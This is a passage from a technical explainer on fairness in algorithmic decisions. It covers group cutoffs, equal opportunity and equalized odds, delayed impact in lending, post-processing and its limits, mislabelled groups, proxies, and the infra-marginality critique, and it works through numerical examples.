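| 0.7 | 10% | +2.7 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2% | +2.7 | −0.1 | −1.9 |

Without a constraint, the cautious lender with c = 0.8 approves only 4% of group 2, and both constraints help the group. With c = 0.7, the lender already approves 9%, close to the best rate for the group, so both constraints push approvals past that rate.

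Group size matters because the smaller group's cutoff moves further. With c = 0.7, equal opportunity leaves group 2's average score unchanged if the group makes up about 3.6% of applicants, and lowers it if the group is smaller.

In the third row, demographic parity causes active harm and equal opportunity does not. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen if the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted downwards, and some further conditions hold. They also found cases in which equal opportunity does harm and demographic parity helps.

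Equal opportunity can also hurt a group by giving it fewer loans. Suppose a fifth of a disadvantaged group has p = 0.95 and the rest have p = 0.05, while the other group is split evenly between p = 0.8 and p = 0.6. With c = 0.7, the lender approves 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. But the TPR is 83% in the first group and 57% in the second, because nearly everyone in the first group who would repay is easy to recognise. If the groups are the same size, the lender can equalize the TPRs at the lowest cost by refusing some of the first group's most reliable applicants, which lowers that group's approval rate to 14%. Demographic parity never has this effect on the group with the lower approval rate.

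### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested these possibilities on the TransUnion scores that Hardt and colleagues used, restricted to black people (18% of the simulated population) and white people (82%). They considered a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (c = 0.8) and one that loses ten times as much (c = 0.91).

For the first bank, demographic parity lowered the average score of black people. Equal opportunity led to about the same change as profit maximisation, so it didn't harm the group or help it much. For the second bank, neither constraint caused active harm. This bank was so cautious and lent so little that the constraints had more room to help.

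The results depend on the assumed gains and penalties, which are the same for everyone and do not come from the data. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, borrowers would break even at a repayment probability of 0.5 instead of 2/3, and more lending would be harmless. A group's average score can also hide losses, since a rule that raises it still leads some members to default.

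If someone can estimate the outcome curve, Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank use it to maximise the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. The solution is again a cutoff. In the two-group example with c = 0.7, the bank would lower group 2's cutoff from 0.7 to 2/3, giving up 4% of its profit from that group. This method doesn't compare group 2 with group 1, so it leaves open how large a gap between them is acceptable.

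### When applicants come back

Liu and colleagues model a single change in scores. Later work studies how the changed scores affect the next decisions. This is part of the study of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports findings that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once it is in use.

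The lender may also benefit from the change. Suppose c = 0.8 and an applicant has p = 0.8, so the lender expects to break even. If the applicant repays, p rises to 0.9 and a second loan is worth 0.1. If the applicant defaults, p falls to 0.6 and the lender refuses the next application. Approving the first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in the second round. If the lender refused the first loan, p would still be 0.8 and a second loan would be worth nothing.

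Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, turn this into a theorem. They compare lenders that put different weights on fairness, after scores have changed. Suppose fairness means helping the worse-off group, and accepting a member of the disadvantaged group at the break-even point makes that person less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Then for any very small weight on fairness, some larger weight is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

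The comparison leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. This hardly matters for small changes, because applicants just below the break-even point cost the lender almost nothing.

If fairness means equality between the groups, as it does for equal opportunity, the theorem needs two more conditions. The lender may refuse more people in the advantaged group, so its gain from the disadvantaged group must exceed the loss from those refusals. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, because that would open a gap in the opposite direction. In experiments with the TransUnion scores, small fairness weights were indeed inferior for a lender that counts only the profits and losses on the loans it makes.

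A lender that counts mistakes can appear to gain even when a borrower defaults, because a person who has defaulted is easier to classify. Suppose c = 0.5, a repaid loan raises an applicant's p from 0.5 to 0.6, and a default lowers it to 0.4. The lender will later be wrong about this applicant half of the time if it refuses the loan, but 40% of the time if it approves it, whether the applicant repays or defaults. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that better accuracy in later rounds is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

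### When people stop applying

Equal opportunity compares only people who apply, and past decisions can influence who does. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Their initial wealth comes from American census data, and the men start out wealthier. A borrower who repays becomes richer, and members of a group apply more often if the group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The lender learns by trial and error, taking into account how its decisions affect future applications. The table shows averages over ten runs for three of the objectives that Palit and colleagues gave the lender.

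| Lender's objective | Total profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal TPRs | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal TPRs had little effect on the wealth gap, well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 332). The lender equalized the rates early on, and after that the penalty no longer influenced its decisions. But men filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person, while the share of women who received a loan in each period fell to 1.8%. The penalty for unequal wealth continued to influence the lender's decisions because the gap tended to reopen. This penalty nearly closed the gap and cost the lender about a third of its profit.

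Palit and colleagues see this as the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues described, but the mechanism is different. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so too much lending can never harm a group. The women fall behind because they receive too few loans. More lending would fix that problem but worsen one caused by too much lending, so a regulator would need to know which problem a real market has.

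### Learning the effects from data

All these results start from an assumed link between decisions and later outcomes. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, try to do without one. Their algorithm, ELF, uses records of past decisions together with a later measurement, such as each applicant's savings rate two years on. It works as follows:

1. Split the records in two, and use one part to train a new classifier that is accurate and seems likely to meet the fairness goal, for example that the average savings rate in a group does not fall.
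2. On the other part, estimate what the later outcomes would have been under the new classifier. Each past case gets a weight equal to the chance of its decision under the new classifier divided by the chance under the old one. If the old model approved such applicants 20% of the time and the new one would do so 40% of the time, approved cases count double.
3. Calculate a confidence bound for the result. Return the classifier if the bound meets the goal, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

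ELF lets the user set in advance a limit on the chance that it returns a classifier that misses the goal. The weights work only if the old model sometimes made every decision the new one might make. A lender that has always used fixed cutoffs has no records of loans to people below them, so it has no evidence about the people a lower cutoff would affect.

Missing outcomes also distort the TPR. If a lender computes it only from the people it approved, the result is 100% in every group, however many good applicants it turned away. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem in a simulated market with credit scores from 1 to 10. The paper reports that methods based on static fairness did not achieve long-term fairness in this market, while its own method kept the true gap in TPRs below the permitted 0.05.

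ELF's guarantee also assumes that the world has not changed since the lender collected the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for delayed effects, because a lender that wants to know how loans affect people after ten years has to learn from loans it made ten years ago.

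## What if the score is imperfect or the group is unknown?

The proofs that group cutoffs are optimal assume that the true success probability p is known, that group labels are correct, and that past decisions neither changed nor hid outcomes. A real lender can only estimate p. Its group records may be wrong or missing, and it sees repayment only among the people it approved.

### How close to p must the score be?

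Hardt and colleagues address the first problem in Theorem 5.6. They measure how far a learned score is from p by the conditional Kolmogorov distance. Take the people in one group with one outcome, such as those in group 1 who would repay, and compare the share whose score is above a cutoff t with the share whose p is above t. The distance d is the largest such difference over all cutoffs, groups and outcomes:

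d = max over a, y and t of |Pr(score > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(p > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

So d is the most that any group's TPR or FPR can change when the lender applies a cutoff to its score instead of to p. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

loss of the best fair rule based on the score ≤ loss of the best fair rule + 2√2 · d.

Here, "fair" can mean either equalized odds or equal opportunity. The best fair rule on the right may use all the features, but by Proposition 5.2 it needs only p and the group.

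A short argument shows why the bound holds and gives a smaller constant. Suppose the best rule under equalized odds has an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 65%, and d is 0.02. With the same cutoffs on the learned score, each group has an FPR of at most 22% and a TPR of at least 63%. The lender can then bring both groups to exactly 22% and 63% by deciding a few cases at random. Both rates are now two points worse, so the lender makes at most two more mistakes per 100 applicants. In general the extra loss is at most d, while the theorem's bound is 2√2 times d, or 5.7 more mistakes per 100 in this example.

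The distance d compares distributions rather than individuals, so it would stay the same if two applicants from the same group with the same outcome swapped scores.

But d can also be large when the score ranks everyone correctly. In the two-group example, a lender could set group cutoffs on p² and lose nothing, because p² puts people in the same order as p. The distance is still 0.41, so the theorem's bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative until the lender converts the score back to p. A calibrated score can also have a large d. Giving everyone their group's base rate produces a calibrated score, but its distance from p in this example is 0.75.

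A lender cannot calculate d, because nobody observes p. The theorem is therefore a reason to train the most accurate score possible and adjust the cutoffs afterwards, but a lender cannot use it to prove that a particular score is good enough.

### When post-processing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the method can do when the model's output is far from p. Nathan Srebro co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. The 2017 paper's example uses the group and one other feature, each of which predicts the outcome well. The table gives a version with 1,000 loan applicants, where the other feature is a clean payment record.

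| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, clean record | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| A = 1, missed payments | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| A = 0, clean record | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| A = 0, missed payments | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The group matches the outcome for 90% of applicants and the payment record for 80%. A model trained to minimize mistakes approves everyone with p above 50%, who are exactly those with A = 1. It ignores the payment record and makes 100 mistakes.

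The lender post-processes these yes-or-no decisions. Within each group, every decision is the same, so the decisions contain no information about who will repay. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to approve the same random share of both groups, and it makes 500 mistakes whatever share it chooses. The result is the same under equal opportunity. But approving everyone with a clean record gives both groups a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, with 200 mistakes.

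The difference can be larger. If group membership predicted the outcome correctly for 99% of applicants and the record did so for 98%, the fair rule would be wrong 2% of the time and the post-processed rule 50% of the time.

In this first example, the failure comes from discarding the score p. If the lender had kept it, it could have approved exactly the people with clean records by setting a cutoff between 69% and 97% for A = 1 and another between 3% and 31% for A = 0. Some training methods discard p by design. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, leads to the same yes-or-no answers here, while the squared loss recovers p if the model is flexible enough.

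In the second example, the squared loss does not help. Suppose the model may use only one feature, perhaps because the lender wants a simple rule. It picks the group over the payment record because the group is the better predictor. The resulting score has one value per group, and post-processing again does no better than chance. The lender could avoid this problem by training a separate one-feature model for each group, since each would have to use the payment record. But the example shows that a model can use its limited capacity on information that the fairness constraint later makes useless.

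Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness should be part of training itself. They propose fitting a model under an approximate equalized-odds constraint on half of the data, then post-processing it on the other half. The first step prevents the failures above. The second is needed because a complex model can satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it on new applicants. Post-processing a yes-or-no model sets only four probabilities, so it is much less prone to overfitting.

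The first step is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. Woodworth and colleagues therefore also study a weaker criterion, which restricts only the correlations between score, group and outcome. For linear models with the squared loss, post-processing the unconstrained model again gives the best solution under that criterion.

### A test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tried to find out how often real datasets resemble these examples by comparing post-processing with methods that change the training data or the training algorithm. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers usually required exact equality from post-processing but let rival methods leave a gap between the groups, and because the rival methods often started from different underlying models. A method could therefore look better because it was allowed a larger gap or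 because its underlying model was more accurate.

To remove the first flaw, they used their linear program for equalized odds with a permitted gap. To remove the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses the group cutoffs that make it as accurate as possible, with no fairness constraint. This reveals how good the underlying score is. The comparison then ran as follows:

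1. Train 1,000 models on a dataset, 50 for each of 20 methods, with randomly chosen settings. Four methods are standard learning algorithms, and the other 16 combine them with five fairness methods.
2. Unprocess all 1,000 models and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Post-process that single model for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

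They did this for five prediction tasks from the American census, once with four racial groups and once with two, and for a survey of medical spending, for a total of 11,000 models. In every case, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

The table shows which method produced the most accurate model in the main experiment, which had four groups. All five models use gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

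| Prediction | Records, millions | Fairness method used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 | None |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 | None |
| Commuting time | 1.4 | Removing correlations with race from the data |
| Change of address | 0.6 | Grid search over fairness penalties |
| Employment | 2.3 | Removing correlations with race from the data |

In three of the five tasks, the best starting point was a model trained with a fairness method. The result supports adjusting the most accurate score available, and using fairness methods in training can improve that score. However, some of these methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train, which may give them an advantage. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

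The evidence is strongest for large tables of data, where gradient boosting probably comes close to p. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. The medical survey, with 49,075 records, gave much noisier results. Two of the tasks in the two-group experiments were also easy tests, because the gap in error rates was below one percentage point before correction. The study covers equalized odds with accuracy as the objective, for a decision maker that is allowed to use race when setting the cutoffs.

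### Newer methods

Jiang and Dobriban use their method of picking target points in the groups' ROC hulls to satisfy several criteria at once. The difficulty is that PPV is a ratio, so a limit on the difference between two groups' PPVs is not linear in the TPR and FPR. They get around this by fixing a target PPV and requiring every group to be within half the permitted gap of it. If the target is 70% and the permitted gap is ten points, for example, each group needs

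65% ≤ good loans / all loans ≤ 75%.

Multiplying by the number of loans turns this into two linear conditions. The computer solves a linear program for each target on a grid and keeps the best solution.

In the two-group example with c = 0.5, no useful rule can make the TPR, FPR and PPV all exactly equal between the groups. But if each may differ by up to 15 percentage points, the lender can use cutoffs of 0.534 and 0.457 and keep 99.1% of its unconstrained utility. The TPRs are then 71.5% and 56.5%, the FPRs are 21.7% and 16.1%, and the PPVs are 76.7% and 63.8%.

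Jiang and Dobriban report that on the COMPAS and census income data, their method approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and PPV parity together, with few changed decisions and nearly the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The census result is more informative because other researchers had found serious problems in how the COMPAS data were gathered, which is why Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out. Jiang and Dobriban warn that with a small sample, estimation errors can make it look as if no rule satisfies all the constraints.

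Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, consider a company that has to tighten its fairness standard after its model is already in use. Retraining a large model for every new standard would be too expensive. Post-processing avoids that. Under demographic parity with accuracy as the objective, all the best cutoffs have the form

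0.5 + t/(2w₁) and 0.5 − t/(2w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of applicants. Only t depends on the permitted gap, and a binary search finds it. In the two-group example, t = 0.118 makes the approval rates equal and keeps 91.0% of the utility. If the company may leave a gap of ten points, t falls to 0.072 and it keeps 96.7%.

Sakata and Fukuchi keep this last step but change the training. They prove a formula for how much accuracy the company regains when it relaxes the standard, and infer that the company regains accuracy more efficiently if more people lie close to the cutoffs of the strictest rule. Their algorithm therefore trains the model's internal representation of the data to put more people near those cutoffs. In their experiments, it achieved better trade-offs than ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that need retraining.

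If the true p were known, no method could beat group cutoffs under demographic parity, so any improvement must come from a better score. Unprocessing the new models, as Cruz and Hardt did with older ones, would show how much better their scores are.

### How much data do the cutoffs need?

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside because a large, reasonably balanced sample determines the group rates very accurately. The error matters for small groups. If a group's true TPR is 64%, an estimate from 100 members who would repay has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. To reduce it to one point, the lender needs about 2,300 such members, regardless of the total number of applicants.

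Woodworth and colleagues give a sample size that is always enough to tell a rule with equal error rates from one with a gap of at least α:

n > 16 · ln(32/δ) / (α² · P),

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer and P is the share of applicants in the rarest combination of group and outcome. For a gap of five points, a 5% chance of error and P = 10%, the formula requires about 414,000 applicants. It is a worst-case guarantee, and a standard approximation needs only about a tenth as many. Both calculations agree on how the requirement grows. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data, and so does detecting the same gap when the rarest combination is four times as rare.

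Requiring exactly equal TPRs in the sample does not help. If the sample contains two people who would repay from one group and three from the other, the TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. Without a lottery, the rates match only if the lender approves all five or none of them, and a match would provide little evidence about future applicants.

### When the group labels are wrong

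A lender may have to fit its rule to old records in which some group labels are wrong, although it can check the group of each new applicant. Awasthi and colleagues study this case for equalized odds, starting from yes-or-no decisions. They prove that post-processing never increases the gap in either error rate if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same group and outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the original decision.
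- For each outcome, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to at most 100%, and neither group's labels are all wrong.

The first condition is plausible if, for example, someone guesses race from surnames while the model predicts repayment from income. It can fail if the guess and the prediction use the same features. The second condition is mild. If either fails, post-processing can widen the gap, and Awasthi and colleagues advise against using it.

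Equal opportunity gives a simple example of the effect of wrong labels. The lender with 100 applicants per group had TPRs of 75% and 50%, and equalised them by rejecting a random third of its approvals in the first group. Suppose 20% of the labels in each group are wrong at random.

| | Correct labels | Wrong in old records only | Wrong in old records and for new applicants | Same, with a correction |
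|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals kept among people labelled as first group | 66.7% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 50.0% |
| TPR, first and second group | 50.0%, 50.0% | 60.6%, 50.0% | 63.5%, 48.1% | 45.0%, 45.0% |
| Expected mistakes | 60 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 63.6 |

The wrong labels mix the groups, so the TPRs in the old records appear to be 72% and 58%. The lender then corrects a gap of 14 points when the real one is 25. This leaves a gap of about 11 points, but the lender makes fewer mistakes than it would with correct labels. Awasthi and colleagues usually found the same pattern in their experiments. They first conjectured that wrong labels never increase the number of mistakes under their conditions. They then found exceptions, and they proved the claim only for a special balanced case.

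The last two columns concern a lender that never sees the true group. This can happen when applicants' labels are randomly altered to protect their privacy. Equalizing the rates between the recorded groups then does not equalize them between the real ones. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) starts instead from a model that does not use the label, calculates its error rates for the real groups from the known rate of alteration, and requires those rates to match in a modified linear program. In the example, the lender has to reject half of the people labelled as first group whom it would otherwise approve, including some who really belong to the second, and both TPRs fall to 45%.

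### When the rule may not use the group

Some decision makers cannot use the group when they decide, for legal reasons discussed in the next section. One response is to train the model to produce similar results for both groups, using the group during training but leaving it out of the model's inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods "disparate learning processes" and study them for approval rates.

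They prove that such a model cannot be more accurate than group cutoffs with the same approval rate in each group, because those cutoffs select the people with the highest p. If the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce the group cutoffs without formally using the group.

If the features only partly reveal a person's group, the model relies on features that correlate with it. Lipton and colleagues simulate an employer whose past hiring depended only on work experience. Women averaged five years of experience and men eleven, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates, without seeing their sex, scored applicants higher for having long hair. This helped some long-haired men, but the model rejected some short-haired women who would have been hired by a model trained without that goal.

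The same happens under equal opportunity. In the two-group example with c = 0.5, suppose the lender knows p but not the group. Applicants live in two districts, with 80% of group 1 in the first and 80% of group 2 in the second, and district is related to repayment only through group. The table compares the best rules.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity, group known | Equal opportunity, only district known |
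|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | 0.5 for everyone | 0.596 and 0.402, by group | 0.661 and 0.352, by district |
| TPR, groups 1 and 2 | 75.0%, 50.0% | 64.4%, 64.4% | 62.5%, 62.5% |
| TPR of group 2 in the first district | 50.0% | 64.4% | 26.7% |
| TPR of group 2 in the second district | 50.0% | 64.4% | 71.5% |
| Share of unconstrained utility | 100% | 94.0% | 85.0% |

Hiding the group more than doubles the lender's loss of utility. It also leaves the fifth of group 2 who live in the first district much worse off than they would be with no fairness constraint, even though the two groups' TPRs are equal. The lender would also benefit from collecting more features that reveal the group, even if those features had nothing to do with repayment. Lipton and colleagues warn about this incentive.

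In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz compared two approaches on real data from the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither approach used the protected attribute as a model input. The first was PF-SMG, an existing algorithm that balances accuracy against the gap in approval rates during training. For the second, they fitted an ordinary logistic regression to 5,000 people, then applied 10,000 pairs of group cutoffs to its scores. They tested both on another 40,222 people.

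The group cutoffs gave better trade-offs throughout. Part of their advantage probably came from using the protected attribute, which PF-SMG's decisions do not depend on. But they were also more accurate at the point where fairness played no role and both groups had nearly the same cutoff, because PF-SMG had only approximated the best cutoff with a gradual transition from refusal to approval.

Wilms and Heitz then examined PF-SMG's decisions when the gap in approval rates was five percentage points. At the same estimated p, people in one group were more likely to get a positive decision than people in the other. The model in effect lowered the cutoff for one group and raised it for the other, without taking the attribute as an input. Its training objective included the gap between the groups, so it could learn which other features to use as substitutes for the attribute. Wilms and Heitz call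 the observation anecdotal, and it concerns one dataset and approval rates, not TPRs. But it fits Lipton and colleagues' theoretical prediction for informative proxies.

### When decisions change or hide the outcome

Even a perfect score with correct group labels can lead to the wrong cutoffs if the recorded outcomes are misleading. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) points out that post-processing with biased validation data does not ensure fairness once the model is in use. Decisions that people made before the model existed are one source of bias.

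Suppose a programme supports students who might drop out, and let Y = 1 mean that a student would drop out *without* support. Each of two groups has 100 students with Y = 1. The programme previously supported 50 of them in group 1 and 10 in group 2, and we assume for simplicity that support always worked. The records therefore contain 50 dropouts in group 1 and 90 in group 2. Among students with Y = 1, a new model selects 80% of those the programme had supported and 40% of those it had not.

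| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded dropouts whom the model selects | 20 of 50 = 40% | 36 of 90 = 40% |
| Students with Y = 1 whom the model selects | 60 of 100 = 60% | 44 of 100 = 44% |

Students who need support are much more likely to get it if they are in group 1. The model still appears to satisfy equal opportunity because the records count students whom the programme helped as never having needed help.

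Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, extend post-processing to this situation. Let Y⁰ be the outcome that would occur without the intervention. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y⁰ = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y⁰ = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

This is the original definition with Y⁰ in place of the recorded outcome. Once the rates for Y⁰ are known, the linear program for yes-or-no decisions works as before. Estimating those rates is the hard part, because nobody observes Y⁰ for the students who received support.

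Mishler and colleagues combine two models, one that uses a student's features to predict the outcome without support and another that predicts who received support. They fill in the missing outcomes with the first model, then use the second to correct the first's errors by giving more weight to unsupported students who resemble the supported ones. The resulting estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the right answer if either model is correct.

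The estimate also depends on two assumptions about past decisions. First, some students of every type must have gone without support, or there is nobody to compare the supported ones with. Second, the records must include everything that influenced both who got support and how they fared. If teachers picked students partly because of unrecorded family problems, the supported students were at greater risk than their records suggest, and the method underestimates how many of them needed help. Collecting more data on the same recorded features would not reveal this error.

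A lender faces the same problem in reverse, because it needs to know whether applicants it refused would have repaid. It can estimate this from similar applicants it approved, provided its loan officers did not rely on impressions missing from the file. A lender that has always used a fixed cutoff has no borrowers below it, so it would have to approve some applicants below the cutoff at random to learn where the new one should be.

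## Is it acceptable to hold groups to different thresholds?

In the two-group example, equal opportunity sets the cutoffs at 0.596 for group 1 and 0.402 for group 2. If two applicants both have p = 0.5, the lender approves the one in group 2 and refuses the one in group 1. The lender treats them differently only because of their group, since they are equally likely to repay and it expects to break even on either.

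### The objection from equal standards

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to race-specific thresholds in court decisions because a court using them may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. A single threshold on risk, p, holds everyone to the same standard and prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detainees.

But a single threshold can produce very unequal error rates. Among Broward County defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it detains 14% of those who are white and 32% of those who are black.

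Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that such a gap can arise even when the court ignores group membership. Suppose every defendant has a risk of either 10% or 50%, and the court detains everyone above 30%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% risk, all released | 80 | 50 |
| Defendants with a 50% risk, all detained | 20 | 50 |
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 72 + 10 = 82 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
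| Share of these whom the court detains | 10/82 = 12% | 25/70 = 36% |

People with the same risk receive the same decision, but the false positive rate (FPR) is three times as high in group 2, entirely because that group has a larger share of high-risk people. In Broward County, black defendants more often have high estimated risks, partly because they are more likely to have prior arrests.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The people at the margin are those right at the threshold, and their risk shows what standard the decision maker applies. An error rate also averages over people far from the threshold, so it can differ between groups even if the standard is the same. The term comes from research on discrimination by people, such as police officers, whose thresholds researchers can't observe and have to infer from statistics about the decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues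 point out that this inference is unnecessary with an algorithm, because anyone with access to it can look up the threshold.

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors, is the latest full statement of the argument. They prove that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the rule that maximises utility violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Swapping the labels, as in the step from detention to lending, extends the result to equal true positive rates. They conclude that a gap in error rates is better evidence of the shape of the risk distributions than of the quality of the decisions.

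*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes a measure of how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on p. The measure is zero if the classifier gives everyone the decision that the threshold would give. But it depends on the true p, which nobody observes, so an auditor could only estimate the measure.

### When equal rates harm the people they should help

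The objection to different thresholds is strongest where a decision affects only the person concerned. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the example of diabetes screening, with data on about 15,000 American adults. Medical researchers recommend a blood test for anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. Under that rule, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans should have the test. Among people without diabetes, the rule still recommends it for 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans.

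To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would have a test that is not worthwhile for them. This would make members of both groups worse off without benefiting anyone.

Places in a medical programme are different, because a place given to one patient is unavailable to another. Corbett-Davies and Goel study a programme for patients with complex needs, using data that closely resemble the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients at a hospital. The programme can take 2% of these patients. Here Y = 1 means the patient will have high medical costs, and D = 1 means the patient gets a place in the programme.

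| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 758 | 205 |
| Equal TPRs | 747 | 113 |

Equal opportunity nearly halves the number of black patients in the programme. More black patients have high costs, so a single threshold gives them the higher TPR, and equalizing the rates means raising their threshold. Among women aged 25 to 34, black patients have the lower TPR, so equalizing the rates brings more of them into the programme. Equal opportunity therefore favours whichever group has the lower TPR under a single threshold, which need not be the disadvantaged one.

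These critics accept different thresholds in some cases, such as when a college values a diverse class, but they object to letting an error rate determine the gap between the thresholds. In their simulation of a million college applicants, every policy that satisfied a causal version of equalized odds admitted a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than some other policy could achieve.

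This second criticism applies to equalized odds more than to equal opportunity. If a college has a fixed number of places, requiring equal TPRs already determines its two thresholds. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which those thresholds generally cannot produce. A rule with equal TPRs can be among the best rules, although Corbett-Davies and Goel see no reason to prefer it to the others.

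### One threshold on which score?

A common threshold treats equally risky people alike only if the score measures risk equally well in every group, and scores that ignore group membership often don't. In the diabetes data, a model without race underestimates the risk of Asian patients and overestimates that of white patients. A threshold of 1.5% on its score corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

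COMPAS scores show a similar problem with sex. Women with a score of seven reoffend about 55% of the time, and men with the same score about 65%. A court that applies one cutoff to both is stricter with women. Some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, therefore use separate risk tools for women and men, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note in the 2018 version of their paper. Treating people with equal risk equally can thus require a decision maker to consider their group, which is also what critics of group thresholds find troubling.

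Even a calibrated score can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to assign black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The score is calibrated within groups, and the same 30% threshold applies to everyone, but only black defendants exceed it.

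Suppose there are 1,000 defendants of each race. Among the black defendants, 400 have a risk of 10%, 400 have a risk of 20% and 200 have a risk of 40%. The court detains the 200 with a 40% risk, of whom 120 are harmless. The false positive rate is 120/800 = 15% for black defendants and zero for white defendants. Comparing error rates would therefore suggest a problem, but testing calibration would not.

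Adjusting the thresholds would be a poor remedy, though. All white defendants have the same score, so the court could match the FPR of 15% only by detaining 150 of them at random, including 30 who would reoffend. If prior arrests are as informative for white defendants as for black ones, the court could use them to detain 80 who would reoffend, while jailing the same number who would not.

In redlining, by contrast, a bank looks only at postcodes and ignores information about the group it wants to refuse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has deliberately designed a risk score this way, but they warn that carelessness can have the same effect. They recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

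Poor data can also disadvantage a group even when the lender uses all the information it has. The less the lender knows about a group's members, the closer each member's estimated p is to the group's average. If that average is below the cutoff, as for group 2 in the two-group example, the lender refuses some people who would repay because it cannot identify them. Hardt and colleagues see equal opportunity as a way to move this "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision maker.

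The equal-standards objection treats people with the same p as alike, while equal opportunity treats people with the same Y as alike. In the two-group example, a common cutoff turns away a larger share of the people who would repay in group 2 than in group 1, because their p is lower on average. A lender cannot treat people alike in both senses unless prediction is perfect or the distributions happen to make those shares equal. It can reduce the conflict by collecting better data. A court can also reduce the harm from errors, for example by ordering community supervision instead of jail.

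### Two explanations for the same data

Hardt and colleagues show that a statistical test cannot determine which comparison is right. They describe two situations that produce identical data, though most people would judge them differently.

In Scenario I, the groups have different repayment rates for reasons the lender does not record. The lender sees each applicant's financial record, which is related to group only through whether the applicant repays. It also sees a feature that reveals the group, such as the language spoken at home. The most accurate score combines the two, so some applicants get lower scores because of their origins.

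In Scenario II, the groups differ in wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, so the most accurate score is wealth. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to demand more wealth from one group than from the other.

The construction uses A = 1 for group 1, A = −1 for group 2, and groups of equal size. The repayment rates are 88% in group 1 and 12% in group 2. In Scenario I, the record follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. The most accurate score is

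R = record + A, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−2R)).

In Scenario II, wealth has the same distribution that R has in Scenario I, and p depends on wealth by the same formula. The outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the best score under equalized odds therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios (Proposition 6.1). An oblivious test uses only such distributions, so it must give the same result for both.

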